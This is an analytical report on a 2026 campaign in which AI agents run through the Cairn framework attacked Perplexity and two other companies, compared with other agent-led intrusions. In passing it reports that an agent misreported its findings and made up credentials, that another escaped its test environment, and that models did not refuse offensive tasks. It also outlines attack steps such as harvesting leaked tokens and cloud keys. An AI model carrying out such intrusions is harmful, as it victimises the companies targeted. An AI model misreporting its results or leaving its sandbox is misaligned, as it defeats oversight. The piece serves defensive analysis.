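The press reported the same findings with different degrees of certainty. Markovic's headline uses "compromised two other companies" without qualification. ThreatRoundup's introduction describes the two companies as "breached", but its more detailed passage qualifies the agent's actions at each with "reportedly". Faisal writes in one place that the attacker "had already breached" the companies and in another that it "appears to have breached" them. The Hacker News used "Reportedly Breaches" in its headline.

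Other outlets were more careful. Nexo Causal refers to signs of successful intrusions, and Antipov refers to a possible compromise and theft of cloud keys. Le Monde Informatique's subheading for its passage on the two companies describes them only as targeted.

All of these accounts are based on Perplexity's report, so their differences don't reflect different evidence. "Targeted" is safe, but it leaves out the most important finding. "Reportedly breached" fits the evidence best. "Compromised" on its own is stronger than what Perplexity said, since the company warned that the agent's records could overstate the breaches.

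It still seems likely that the agent gained some access at both companies. The reported weaknesses are specific, and both are ordinary mistakes that intruders have exploited for years. A model that misreads a reply is also more likely to exaggerate one step than to invent a whole series of them. The details that matter most to the victims are much less certain, including how far the agent went beyond the workspace and the demonstration environment, and whether the AWS keys worked.

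### What could settle it

The coverage up to 4 December contains no confirmation or denial from either company. Their silence is weak evidence either way. Perplexity withheld their names, so a company that commented would identify itself as a victim, and one that had found no intrusion would have little to gain from commenting.

The companies' own records could still show what happened. Nexo Causal lists what forensic investigators would examine after an attack like the one on Perplexity: request times, the accounts and network addresses behind the requests, any calls to the cloud metadata service, and any use of the credentials the attacker found. At Company A, the service's logs may show whether someone used the customer's token from an unfamiliar address and what they changed in the workspace. AWS's audit logs could show whether anyone used the stolen keys, and for what.

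Company B may have a harder task, because companies often keep fewer logs for a demonstration environment than for a live product. Even without logs, its investigators could look for the extra account or program that the agent reportedly left behind. They could also check whether the AWS keys in the environment were real. If so, the AWS account's billing records might show use that the company can't explain.

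## How much of the attack did the AI carry out on its own?

AI agents seem to have planned and carried out most of the steps. The operator chose the goal and probably the targets. It isn't known how often the operator stepped in, or which language model drove the agents.

### How Cairn divides up the work

Cairn coordinated a group of AI agents, which most accounts call "the agent". According to Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, Cairn's developer describes it as a general-purpose problem-solving engine. It tries to connect a known start to a desired end "through an unknown state space". A state space is the set of all the situations a search could reach, and this one is unknown because Cairn only learns where a path leads by trying it.

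*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes Cairn more fully, based on a study of exposed Cairn control panels by the security company NorForge. Each project has a starting point, called the origin, and a goal. To get from one to the other, the agents alternate between "facts" and "intents". A fact is something an agent has discovered, or believes it has, and an intent is what it has decided to do next. The agents post their facts on a board that every worker agent in the project can read. A worker takes up a task and reports what it found, which may suggest further tasks.

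The same method would work for a harmless problem. Suppose a charity has lost the signed copy of its lease somewhere in its computer files. The board might fill up like this.

| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Origin | The charity signed the lease in spring 2019 |
| 2 | Goal | Find the signed copy |
| 3 | Intent | Search the folder named "Leases" |
| 4 | Intent | Search the emails from 2019 |
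| 5 | Fact | The folder contains only an unsigned draft, dated 14 March (dead end) |
| 6 | Fact | An email mentions that the office scanner named its files by date |
| 7 | Intent | Open the scans made in the two weeks after 14 March |
| 8 | Fact | The scan from 22 March is the signed lease |

Two workers can run the first two searches at the same time. Neither finds the lease, but entry 7 combines the date from the folder search with the clue from the email. The charity's manager wrote only the first two entries and didn't have to foresee the rest.

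Snorre explains that a human operator can add "hints" to the board, which the agents then use along with their own facts. If the manager had remembered that the landlord signed on 22 March and added that as a one-line hint, the search would have been much shorter.

### 277 tasks in less than a day

The most detailed evidence of the agents' independence comes from files on the attacker's exposed server. Cornelißen reports that in one campaign the agent created 277 tasks in just under 20 hours, 276 of them on its own. The remaining one presumably came from the operator's original goal. Markovic puts the time at 19.5 hours and attributes the 276 follow-up tasks, up to 14 of which ran at once, to a single worker.

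Antipov places these figures in one of the parallel campaigns, not the attack on Perplexity. The target was probably Company A, because Cornelißen's next sentence describes the search through old code and its copies, which is how the agent reportedly found the token it used there. The same operator used the same framework against Perplexity, so the agents probably worked in a similar way, but the coverage gives no task count for the Perplexity attack.

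The worker created a new task about every four minutes, on average, for 19.5 hours. One person could hardly have thought up or approved each task at that pace without a break. A team working in shifts could have, but would have gained little from using agents. The pace is good evidence that software chose most of the steps, though it doesn't rule out someone checking the board every few hours.

The limit of 14 tasks at a time also suggests that the tasks were short. Fourteen tasks running for the whole 19.5 hours would add up to 273 hours of work. If the agents completed all 277 tasks, the average one took no more than about an hour, and probably much less, since 14 was the maximum.

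According to Markovic, Perplexity also counted 37 lines of attack that the agent had marked as dead ends, and later tasks used 19 of them as the starting point for something new. Markovic doesn't make clear whether all 37 came from the campaign with the 277 tasks, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Persistence and skill

The figures are good evidence that the agent was persistent. It continued for most of a day and went back to about half of the approaches it had given up on. Human attackers get tired, get bored or move on to easier targets, but an agent keeps going as long as the software generates tasks and someone pays for the model.

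Persistence can make up for a lack of skill. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a way in, and the attempts don't affect each other. Someone who gives up after 20 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding, while an agent that makes 276 has a 94% chance. But if there is no weakness, the chance stays at zero however many attempts are made. Perplexity says its controls blocked every attempt. If so, a few hundred more of the same quality wouldn't have helped.

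The number of tasks is a poor measure of skill, partly because it depends on how finely the agent divides the work. An agent could treat a search of 4,000 copies of some code as one task, or split the same search into 200 tasks of 20 copies each. Some of the 277 tasks may also have been near-duplicates.

The returns to dead ends are just as hard to interpret. In the lease example, going back to the failed folder search was clever because the draft's date had become useful. An agent that tried the same folder again without new information would also have returned to a dead end. Markovic's wording suggests that the later tasks tried something new, which is more impressive than repetition, but the coverage doesn't report how many of the 19 returns produced anything useful.

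In another Cairn campaign, against universities in East Asia, one attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours, according to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026).

To judge the agent's skill, an investigator would need to know how many of the 277 tasks contributed to the reported break-in. If only 8 did, the agent may have been searching almost blindly. The investigator could also have a human tester and an ordinary scanner try the same target, with its owner's permission, and compare the results. The press accounts include neither the task count nor such a comparison.

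### Five meanings of "autonomous"

According to Faisal, Perplexity described the attack as one of the earliest recorded in which a "fully autonomous" AI agent targeted a large technology company. Faisal also writes that an operator had set the agent's goal. Both statements can be true, because "autonomous" can mean several things.

| Part of the attack | Who was responsible? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
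| Choosing the goal | The operator | Perplexity's account of Cairn, and the same specific aim in three campaigns |
| Choosing the targets | Probably the operator | How others have used Cairn |
| Planning the steps | Mostly the agents | Task records from one campaign |
| Carrying out the steps | Mostly the agents | Perplexity's logs and the attacker's files |
| Running without supervision | Unknown | No published record of the operator's activity |

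The goal is the part of the attack most likely to have come from a person. Antipov reports that all three campaigns were after the same two models on Amazon Bedrock. Agents working on three separate targets would be unlikely to settle on such a specific aim on their own. This is the main difference from the July attack on Hugging Face, where Tuquero reports that nobody had asked the agents to break in.

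Whether the agent chose its own target is less certain because the operator's exact instructions aren't public. The operator may have told it to get credentials from Perplexity, or to find Bedrock credentials anywhere, which would have left the choice of target to the agent. The first instruction seems more likely because the operator in the university campaign supplied a list of addresses, according to Zorz, and the tasks that Snorre studied included lists of online shops.

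Even an agent with a fixed target can harm someone the operator never named. At Company A, the agent reportedly took over the workspace of a customer whose token it had found in old code. The operator probably didn't know about that token in advance, so the agent may effectively have chosen this victim itself.

The agents also did most of the planning, but the figure of 276 out of 277 tasks created by agents can overstate their share. The count excludes hints from operators. An operator could have changed the direction of the whole campaign by adding ten detailed hints, and the count would have stayed the same.

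The evidence that AI carried out the steps is stronger. Cornelißen reports that coding agents, AI agents made to write and run programs, did the work. But the attack also needed proxies, disposable email addresses, a server and access to a language model. The operator must have arranged at least some of these beforehand, and it's unclear from the coverage who registered the accounts or paid the bills.

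### How closely did the operator watch?

ThreatRoundup writes that "one person typed a goal into an AI tool" and that the tool then spent weeks attacking on its own. Neither claim is established. The operator could be a group. The longest run with task records in the press accounts lasted 19.5 hours, and it may have been part of a different campaign from the one against Perplexity. Le Monde Informatique more cautiously describes an operation that could continue without constant human intervention. That description allows for occasional intervention, and other users of Cairn have intervened in this way.

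The gap in reported activity between 28 October and 2 November may be a sign of a human decision. There is no obvious reason why a program that creates a new task every few minutes would stop for five days. The operator may have read the first results, changed the settings and started a second run. But the agents could also have been working on the other two companies, or the coverage may have left out some low-level activity.

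The files Perplexity found probably weren't enough to determine how much of the attack the AI carried out on its own. A full record of the operator's instructions and hints would most likely be in the central control system, which the company couldn't access. Perplexity may have seen no sign of intervention, but the published evidence doesn't establish that the attack was "fully autonomous".

The press accounts also don't name the language model, and there may have been more than one. Cairn organises the work, but the model interprets the results and suggests what to try next, so Cairn could perform much better or worse with a different model. Without knowing the model, it's impossible to tell whether a developer's safeguards against misuse failed or the operator used a model that had none.

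Knowing where the model ran could help show how much the operator did. If the agents used a model hosted by a commercial provider, the provider may have kept records of the requests, including text the operator wrote. If the operator downloaded a model and ran it privately, no such outside record would exist.

### A new kind of attacker?

CISA's view is that frameworks like the one used here speed up familiar techniques, which fits a human attacker with faster automation better than a new kind of attacker. Some of the coverage does present the agent as a new kind of attacker. Rochefort (2026), in *Comment une IA autonome a ciblé Perplexity pour voler des identifiants cloud*, describes an AI that kept trying and changed tactics whenever it was blocked, and sees this as a sign of how much hacking is changing.

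The agent's persistence does little to support the first view, because an ordinary script will also keep guessing file names for as long as it is programmed to. The agent's change of tactics is more important, since a script can switch methods only in ways its author anticipated.

Well-written scripts could have produced most of the activity that Perplexity's logs reportedly recorded, including the heavy traffic, the guessed file names and the switching between accounts. The signs of adaptation are mainly in the attacker's files: tasks that grew out of earlier findings, returns to dead ends, and the reported path at Company A from an old token to a customer's workspace and then to AWS credentials. A script could have found the token by its format, but it would have needed much more specific instructions to work out what the token gave access to and continue from there.

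So the best evidence for a new kind of attacker comes from records that Perplexity itself treated with caution. That caution applies more to the break-ins than to the planning. An agent can easily record a theft that never happened, but it's harder to see how a misreading could produce 276 tasks that didn't exist. If half of the agent's "facts" were wrong, its plans would have been poor, but it would still have made them itself.

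The second reading better explains who attacked Perplexity. A person or group wanted access to two particular models and used software to try to get it. But "faster automation" leaves out that the software also did the planning, which attackers previously had to do themselves or write into their scripts. The same operator also ran campaigns against at least three companies at about the same time.

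How much this changes hacking depends largely on how many hours the operator put in, which nobody has published. If each campaign took ten minutes to set up and the agents did the rest, one person could attack dozens of companies a day. If the operator spent those two weeks reading the agents' notes and adding hints, the agents worked more like a team of fast but unreliable assistants.

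## Who was behind the attack, and why did they want access to AI models?

Nobody has publicly identified the operator or established what the access was for. Le Monde Informatique's article of 4 December, one of the latest, attributes the campaign only to an autonomous agent. The goal was access to two unnamed models on Amazon Bedrock, and it was the same in all three campaigns, according to ThreatRoundup. Thieves usually resell this kind of access or use it themselves. Resale is the best-documented motive, so it's a reasonable first guess, but nothing published about this attack confirms it.

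### Why the tool doesn't identify its user

Cairn is public, and several groups have used it. Amazon has linked another Cairn campaign to Chinese hackers, but that doesn't mean this operator was Chinese. The rest of the toolkit is just as common. According to Markovic, each worker agent ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux built for security testing. Anyone can download it for free, and many students and professional testers do.

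Suppose 300 people use a hacking tool, and 20 of them work for one known group. If all 300 were equally likely to have carried out an attack, the chance that the attacker belonged to that group would be only 1 in 15. Investigators would learn much more from something that few people have, such as a server the attacker had used before, a payment record or a custom script. Perplexity found custom scripts on the exposed server, so another company may one day recognise them from an earlier attack.

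### From stolen keys to a market

The security company Sysdig first reported LLMjacking in May 2024. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, writes that the early thieves took cloud credentials, checked which AI services the account had, and tried to use them. According to CyberInsider, attackers soon began switching on models the account's owner had never activated, and Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on 11 July 2024 alone. Morin reports that attackers sought a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek within days of its release, so this operator's interest in the latest generation wasn't unusual.

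By early 2026, thieves were selling access on an organised market. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine. Researchers at Pillar Security traced the attacks to a supply chain for finding exposed AI systems, checking that they worked and selling access to them. Morin points out that this lets people with no technical skill buy stolen access.

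Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled in 2026. It was published on 2 November, coincidentally the day of the heaviest traffic against Perplexity. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some criminals break in while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and resell it. According to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), one way criminals gained access was by using valid credentials found in public code repositories, the same kind of place the agent in the Perplexity case searched.

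In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim hadn't been using the AI service. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) explains that the attackers used stolen keys to switch on services such as Bedrock themselves. A key with broad permissions can therefore be valuable even if its owner doesn't use AI. The AWS keys from Company A and Company B may have been too limited for this, or the agent may not have considered it.

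### An intruder who reached Bedrock

On 28 November 2025, an intruder used a misplaced key to take full control of an AWS account in under ten minutes, then ran AI models on it. Brucato and Clark investigated the case for Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, and described it in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026).

The intruder began with valid test credentials that someone had left in publicly readable storage. These gave restricted access to Bedrock, but they also allowed changes to a small automated program that ran with administrator rights. The intruder altered that program to obtain an administrator's key, then used 19 identities within the account and copied secrets, logs and internal data.

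The account contained signs that its owner used AI, and the intruder soon turned to Bedrock. After checking that the owner hadn't switched on the log that records requests to models, the intruder ran nine models from five companies. The intruder seems to have tried whatever was available, whereas the operator in the Perplexity case had two particular models in mind from the start.

The intruder also rented a powerful computer of the kind used to train AI models, at $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes. That cost the victim about $3, but a month's use would have cost roughly $23,600. Brucato and Clark couldn't tell whether the intruder wanted to train a model or resell the computing power.

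Sysdig had detailed records of what this intruder did after getting in, but the purpose was still unclear. Perplexity had less evidence, because the operator apparently never got to use the two models.

Attribution in this case was also uncertain. The comments in the intruder's code were in Serbian, which Brucato and Clark thought probably indicated where the intruder came from. But they concluded that a language model had probably written the code, because of its comments, its thorough error handling and the speed at which the intruder produced it. A language model will write comments in any common language on request, so an intruder can easily plant a false clue. The comments are still some evidence that the intruder spoke Serbian, but weaker evidence than if a person had clearly written them.

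### What a victim could pay

Bedrock's published prices give an idea of how large the bill could be. ModelIndex.ai's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) list the same standard rates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's current flagship models: $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it writes. Both models came out after the attack on Perplexity ended, so neither can have been one of the operator's two targets.

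The number of requests in this example comes from a real case that Sugue describes, in which an attacker made more than 500,000 in under eight hours. The request sizes are invented.

| Type of request | Tokens sent | Tokens written | Cost of one | Cost of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 500 | 500 | $0.024 | $12,000 |
| Summary of a long document | 10,000 | 1,000 | $0.12 | $60,000 |
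| Step by an agent with a long history | 200,000 | 10,000 | $2.00 | $1,000,000 |

The cost of a request depends heavily on its length. An agent's requests can be especially long because each one may include everything the agent has done so far. Providers charge much less for text a model has recently processed, and Fable 5.2's rate is $0.20 per million tokens. If all the text sent in the last row qualified for this discount, the total would fall to about $220,000, plus a charge for storing the text.

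Real bills have reached similar levels. Muncaster reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and that totals at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off access. In the case with 500,000 requests, the victim's bill was almost $1 million. If those requests accounted for the whole bill, they cost nearly $2 each, which would fit long requests like those in the last row.

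Prices were higher during the attack on Perplexity. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the previous version of Fable cost $10 and $50. At those rates, the 500,000 document summaries would have cost $75,000 instead of $60,000.

### Who would notice the theft?

The signs that a key has been stolen come mostly from how it is used. Brucato and Clark consider it a warning sign when an account starts running models that nobody in the organisation uses. They note that AWS can log model use and publishes an example rule that limits an organisation's accounts to approved models. The log and the rule help only if the customer has turned them on.

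Cloud platforms can warn customers about unusual spending, but only if the customer has set up the alerts, according to Allan Juma of the security company ESET, quoted in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026). Google recommends that security staff review billing data with the finance team. It also advises companies to set spending caps and to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical incident.

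Stolen use of AI models is easier to spot in a small account than in a large one. If a thief runs up $2,000 a day in charges, a company that normally spends $50 a day will see its bill rise about fortyfold, but one that spends $50,000 a day will see a rise of only 4%, which could look like normal variation. That might make a heavy user of AI, like Perplexity, an attractive target.

The companies that make the models can check who their customers are. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5.2 only through a verification programme. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. But checking a customer's identity doesn't reveal whether someone has since stolen their key. The coverage of the Perplexity attack doesn't report what Amazon or the makers of the two models do to detect stolen access.

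### What might the operator have wanted?

The following motives are all inferences from other cases and from what the operator was looking for. They can overlap, since someone could use stolen access to run attacks and sell whatever they didn't use.

The operator may have wanted to resell access. Tredger reports that one underground service sells unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google believes the service relies on stolen keys to make a profit. At the published price of $40 per million output tokens, $60 buys only 1.5 million, so a seller who paid that price would lose money on any heavy user. The newest models would presumably attract the most buyers. Resale would also explain why the operator went after at least three companies, since a seller needs new keys whenever owners cancel the old ones.

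The operator may simply have wanted to run expensive models without paying. Some of the attackers in Mandiant's cases used stolen access for their own operations, according to Sugue. But the campaign needed a language model, a server and about 290 proxies, and someone who only wanted cheap AI could have used a less expensive model. This motive is more plausible if the operator expected to use the models heavily.

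**Anonymity.** A provider's records link each request to an account, so a request made with a stolen key is linked to the victim's account. David adds that the resale services hide where requests come from. This would appeal to anyone who planned to use a model for something illegal. But it doesn't explain the interest in two particular models, because a stolen key for almost any model would hide the user's identity just as well. Anonymity seems more likely to have been a side benefit than the main aim.

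The operator may have been unable to get the two models legitimately. Mythos 5.2 requires vetting, as its predecessor did at the time of the attack, and some developers don't serve customers in certain countries. A key from an approved company could have let the operator avoid those checks. This would explain the narrow goal better than a wish to save money. But it isn't clear from the press accounts whether either model was restricted. "Latest-generation frontier models" could equally mean two products that any company can buy.

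Criminals were already using hijacked AI models to carry out further attacks. On 23 October, the day before the first suspicious account appeared at Perplexity, Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers had built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Juma suggests that models able to find software weaknesses give criminals another reason to hijack cloud accounts.

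The operator was already running AI agents against several companies, so a stronger model would have been immediately useful, but also expensive. If each of the 277 tasks in the best-documented campaign had used 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, at $8 and $40 per million, each task would have cost $18. The whole campaign would have cost about $5,000 for less than a day's work. With a stolen key, the victim would have paid. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Sugue's publication that securing these resources would help protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

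The operator's most likely motives seem to be reselling access to the models or using them in further attacks. Both have clear precedents, and the newest models would be especially valuable for either purpose. It's difficult to choose between these motives without knowing which models the operator wanted. If they were ordinary commercial products, resale would look more likely. If at least one was a restricted model with looser cybersecurity safeguards, an operator who was already attacking companies would have had an obvious use for it, though buyers might also have paid well for access.

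## How does the attack compare with others run by AI agents?

AI agents had broken into large technology companies a year before the attack on Perplexity, and several security companies had documented attacks with Cairn before Perplexity published its report. The case stands out mainly because the operator had a narrow goal and because Perplexity could study both its own logs and the attacker's files.

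This comparison covers only attacks that an operator ordered. It leaves out incidents like the July intrusion at Hugging Face, in which a laboratory's agent left its test environment with "nobody directing it", according to Akamai. Sophos calls that incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

### Was it one of the first?

According to Faisal, Perplexity considers the attack one of the first known by a fully autonomous agent on a large technology company. That claim is vague enough to be hard to disprove, but an earlier case had most of the same features.

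Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The early targets included technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and investigators confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic calls this the first documented case in which an AI agent got into confirmed high-value targets, "including major technology corporations and government agencies".

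Perplexity could reply that the earlier campaign wasn't fully autonomous. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in or using stolen credentials. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes; in another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times coincided, and so did the longest, the operator contributed only about 3 to 5% of the total time. Anthropic's estimate implies a larger human share for the whole campaign, 10 to 20%, perhaps because it includes choosing targets and setup.

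If a few minutes of human approvals mean that an attack isn't "fully autonomous", the attack on Perplexity might not be either. Nobody has published a record of what its operator did, so it isn't clear that the operator was less involved.

The 2025 campaign is also a reason to be cautious about the agent's notes on Company A and Company B. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results carefully. Working credentials are also the most important thing the agent reportedly took from the two companies, and Perplexity didn't test them.

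Another case became public about six weeks before the first suspicious account appeared at Perplexity. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. That is an average of at least one every 11 seconds, assuming "thousands" means at least 2,000.

The attacker, who probably wanted money, first broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built the group of agents from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents fixed technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator. But they already had instructions for finding and collecting credentials, so they may have had less planning to do than Cairn's agents.

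A narrower version of Perplexity's claim is more plausible. Perplexity may be one of the first named technology companies to describe, from its own records, an attack that an operator ordered and AI agents mostly carried out. The report on the 2025 campaign doesn't name the technology companies, and most of the victims in later cases are also anonymous.

### Other attacks with Cairn

Other companies had also found Cairn in real attacks before Perplexity did. On 23 November, nine days before Perplexity's report, Zeljka Zorz wrote that Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document such a case.

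In September, Gambit Security reported on a criminal campaign against online marketplaces. Snorre explains that Gambit had recovered one of the attacker's servers and found Cairn on it, along with other tools for running AI agents. Such tools often have a browser-based control panel that people sometimes forget to protect, so NorForge looked for more of these tools with Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

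Most of the panels required a login, but some were open to anyone. After NorForge excluded empty panels, demonstrations and what looked like legitimate penetration tests, more than 20 remained that were probably malicious.

Fourteen of these panels seemed to belong to one Chinese-language group, which had created more than 1,100 projects, or about 80 per panel. Its targets were mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia. The group apparently wanted lasting access to online shops and payment systems to make money from later. By contrast, the operator in the Perplexity case is known to have targeted only three companies, seeking one particular kind of access.

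Each project is only an attempt, so 1,100 projects doesn't mean 1,100 victims. Some succeeded, at least according to Cairn. Snorre shows a project from one of the panels in which the software marked its goal as met after planting a hidden way into the website of a major US retailer.

In *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, Arghire (2026) attributes the abuse of Cairn to at least three attackers. The headline refers to more than 100 hacked organisations, while the short description refers to operations that "hit hundreds". The larger number may include organisations that were attacked but not breached.

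*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the clearest count of successes. According to Mirko Zorz's summary of the study, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained access or data at 10 of them. Seven of the targets were in semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society.

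Cairn's logs recorded access to more than a million member records at a US teachers' union. The attackers overwrote a live ballot document at an industry standards body and created administrator accounts at a semiconductor company. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) adds that the findings don't establish that the attackers copied every record they could open.

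The operators often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. But they could step in during an operation, and they sometimes supplied their own research. One task came with shared passwords for several of the target's sites, which somebody must have collected beforehand. One such password could matter more than 50 of the tasks an agent creates for itself.

Unit 42 also identified the language models the attackers used, which nobody has done publicly for the Perplexity case. Thirteen operations ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and twelve on two versions of DeepSeek V4. According to Mirko Zorz, neither company's models refused the work. The attackers seem to have compared the models, and they switched from DeepSeek's Flash version to its Pro version to retry targets they had failed to breach. So at least one group using Cairn apparently thought a better model would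 help it break in, which makes it a little more plausible that Perplexity's attacker wanted the two Bedrock models for further attacks.

In the university campaign that Amazon described, a long run of failures ended suddenly. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours trying to get into a poorly protected database server and failed. They then collected about 80 real usernames from public sources and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, none of which worked.

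Finally, the agents turned to an open-source medical imaging application and found a previously unreported flaw. Zeljka Zorz writes that they went from exploring the application to writing files on its server in about 11 minutes. The two failed efforts had taken about 120 times as long. In a later session, the agents gained full control of the machine.

The operator intervened in one session to give the agents a route into a second university's network and direct them to other machines there. Amazon's analysts believe the attacker had used the same flaw to get into that network.

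For the first 22 hours, the university's defences worked on the systems the agents had tried, but this didn't show that they would work on others. Similarly, two weeks of failed attempts against Perplexity are good evidence about the parts of the service that the agent tested, but much weaker evidence about any part it never reached.

### Comparing the results

This table compares the main cases.

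| Attack | Goal | Known human part | Duration | Reported success | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Intelligence | Chose targets and approved major steps | Several days or more | A handful of about 30 targets | The AI company's records |
| Credential theft, reported September 2026 | Probably money | Broke in first and set up the agents | Under six hours | Thousands of credentials | Investigation by Google's Mandiant |
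| Largest group in NorForge's study | Money from online shops | Set tasks, apparently with automation | No total available | No total available for over 1,100 projects | Open control panels |
| Chip, defence and civil-society targets | Probably intelligence | Chose targets and goals, sometimes supplied research | 20 minutes to over 50 hours per operation | Access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations | Cairn's logs |
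| East Asian universities | Control of machines | Supplied targets and a goal, intervened in one session | Nearly a day before the first break-in | One university, probably a second | Open Cairn system |
| Perplexity, Company A and Company B | Access to two AI models | Set the goal and probably chose the targets | About two weeks at Perplexity | None at Perplexity, reported break-ins at the other two | Perplexity's logs and an open server |

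The attack on Perplexity may have lasted longer than most of the others partly because it failed. An agent that achieves its goal after three hours can stop, while one that keeps failing may continue until its operator gives up, so a long attack doesn't necessarily mean the attacker was more capable.

The success rates are even harder to compare. In Unit 42's study, the attackers obtained access or data from 10 of at least 19 targeted organisations, a success rate of at most 53%. The success rate for the 25 operations is unknown because the researchers couldn't match all of them to targets. The attackers also tried some organisations more than once, which gave them more chances to succeed.

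Another campaign had a much lower confirmed success rate, at less than 1%. IT Brew reports that the attacker went after more than 460 targets, using both AI agents and manual work, and that researchers could confirm only three successes. Some of the difference probably comes from how the attackers chose their targets, and some from what the researchers could confirm. The attacker may have tried many of the 460 targets only briefly, whereas a 50-hour operation gives an agent time to explore one organisation in depth.

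The number of projects is a poor guide to how many succeeded. The largest group in NorForge's study had 1,100 projects. If each had a different target, about seven would have succeeded at the lower of these rates and almost 580 at the higher.

The Perplexity campaigns can't narrow this range. Two reported break-ins among three known targets give a success rate of 67%, but the operator may have had many other targets. If there were 30 in total and the other 27 attacks failed, the rate would be 7%.

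The attacker's goal also affects what counts as success. For an attacker collecting any credentials available, each one is a gain. The operator in the Perplexity case wanted two specific models, and by that standard all three campaigns apparently failed.

### Why researchers can see these attacks

Much of this evidence exists only because attackers left their systems open. NorForge found unprotected control panels, Amazon found a Cairn system without a login, and Perplexity found a server full of files that anyone could read.

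Unit 42 reports that in the campaign with more than 460 targets, the agent exposed the attackers' tools and some of their targets to researchers by starting a file server in its home directory. Something similar may have happened on the server that Perplexity found.

This makes careless attackers easier to study than careful ones. Suppose 100 operators each attack ten organisations. Twenty leave their servers open and break into two organisations each, while the other 80 protect their servers and break into five each. Researchers who see only the open servers would count 40 break-ins in 200 attacks, a success rate of 20%. The true rate is 44%, because the operators they can't see succeed more often.

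The error could also go the other way, because careful operators may choose better-defended targets and succeed less often. Without a sample of both groups, the size and direction of the error remain unknown.

The open servers may also make attacks look more autonomous than they usually are. An operator who checks on the agents every hour is more likely to notice an exposed folder and close it than one who types in a goal and leaves for the weekend. Researchers would then see more of the attacks that ran with little supervision.

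Conclusions about who uses Cairn have the same weakness. All the malicious panels NorForge found appeared to belong to attackers who wanted money. Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity, but assumed that state-sponsored groups would know how to secure a control panel. About a month later, Amazon described an unprotected Cairn system that it linked to a Chinese attacker, though this doesn't establish that the attacker worked for the state. Unit 42 has only moderate confidence that the operations it studied were China-linked intelligence collection, and EconoTimes notes that the evidence doesn't confirm that the Chinese government was involved.

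Other kinds of evidence don't depend on an attacker's open server, but they also have gaps. Anthropic could see how the hackers used Claude, but not what they did with other companies' models. A company that makes or hosts a model can't observe attackers who run a different one on their own machines.

Victims can investigate an attack without relying on the attacker's mistakes, as long as they know it happened. Ransomware victims always find out, because the attacker demands payment. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which agents got through a company's defences and did work that would normally take human teams about two weeks. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker described the use of AI. An attacker demanding money has a reason to sound formidable, so the investigators' findings are better evidence than the attacker's account.

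Unusually, Perplexity had records from both sides of an attack. If the exposed files contain the agent's notes on Perplexity, the company could check them against its own logs. For example, if the agent recorded 200 facts about Perplexity's systems and 30 were wrong, the 15% error rate would give outsiders some idea of how far to trust its notes on Company A and Company B. The press accounts don't mention any such comparison.

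### The wave of autumn 2026

The campaign against Perplexity took place as attacks with AI agents were becoming common. CISA's alert of 30 November refers to "numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. A spokesperson declined to say exactly how many federal agencies these attacks had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

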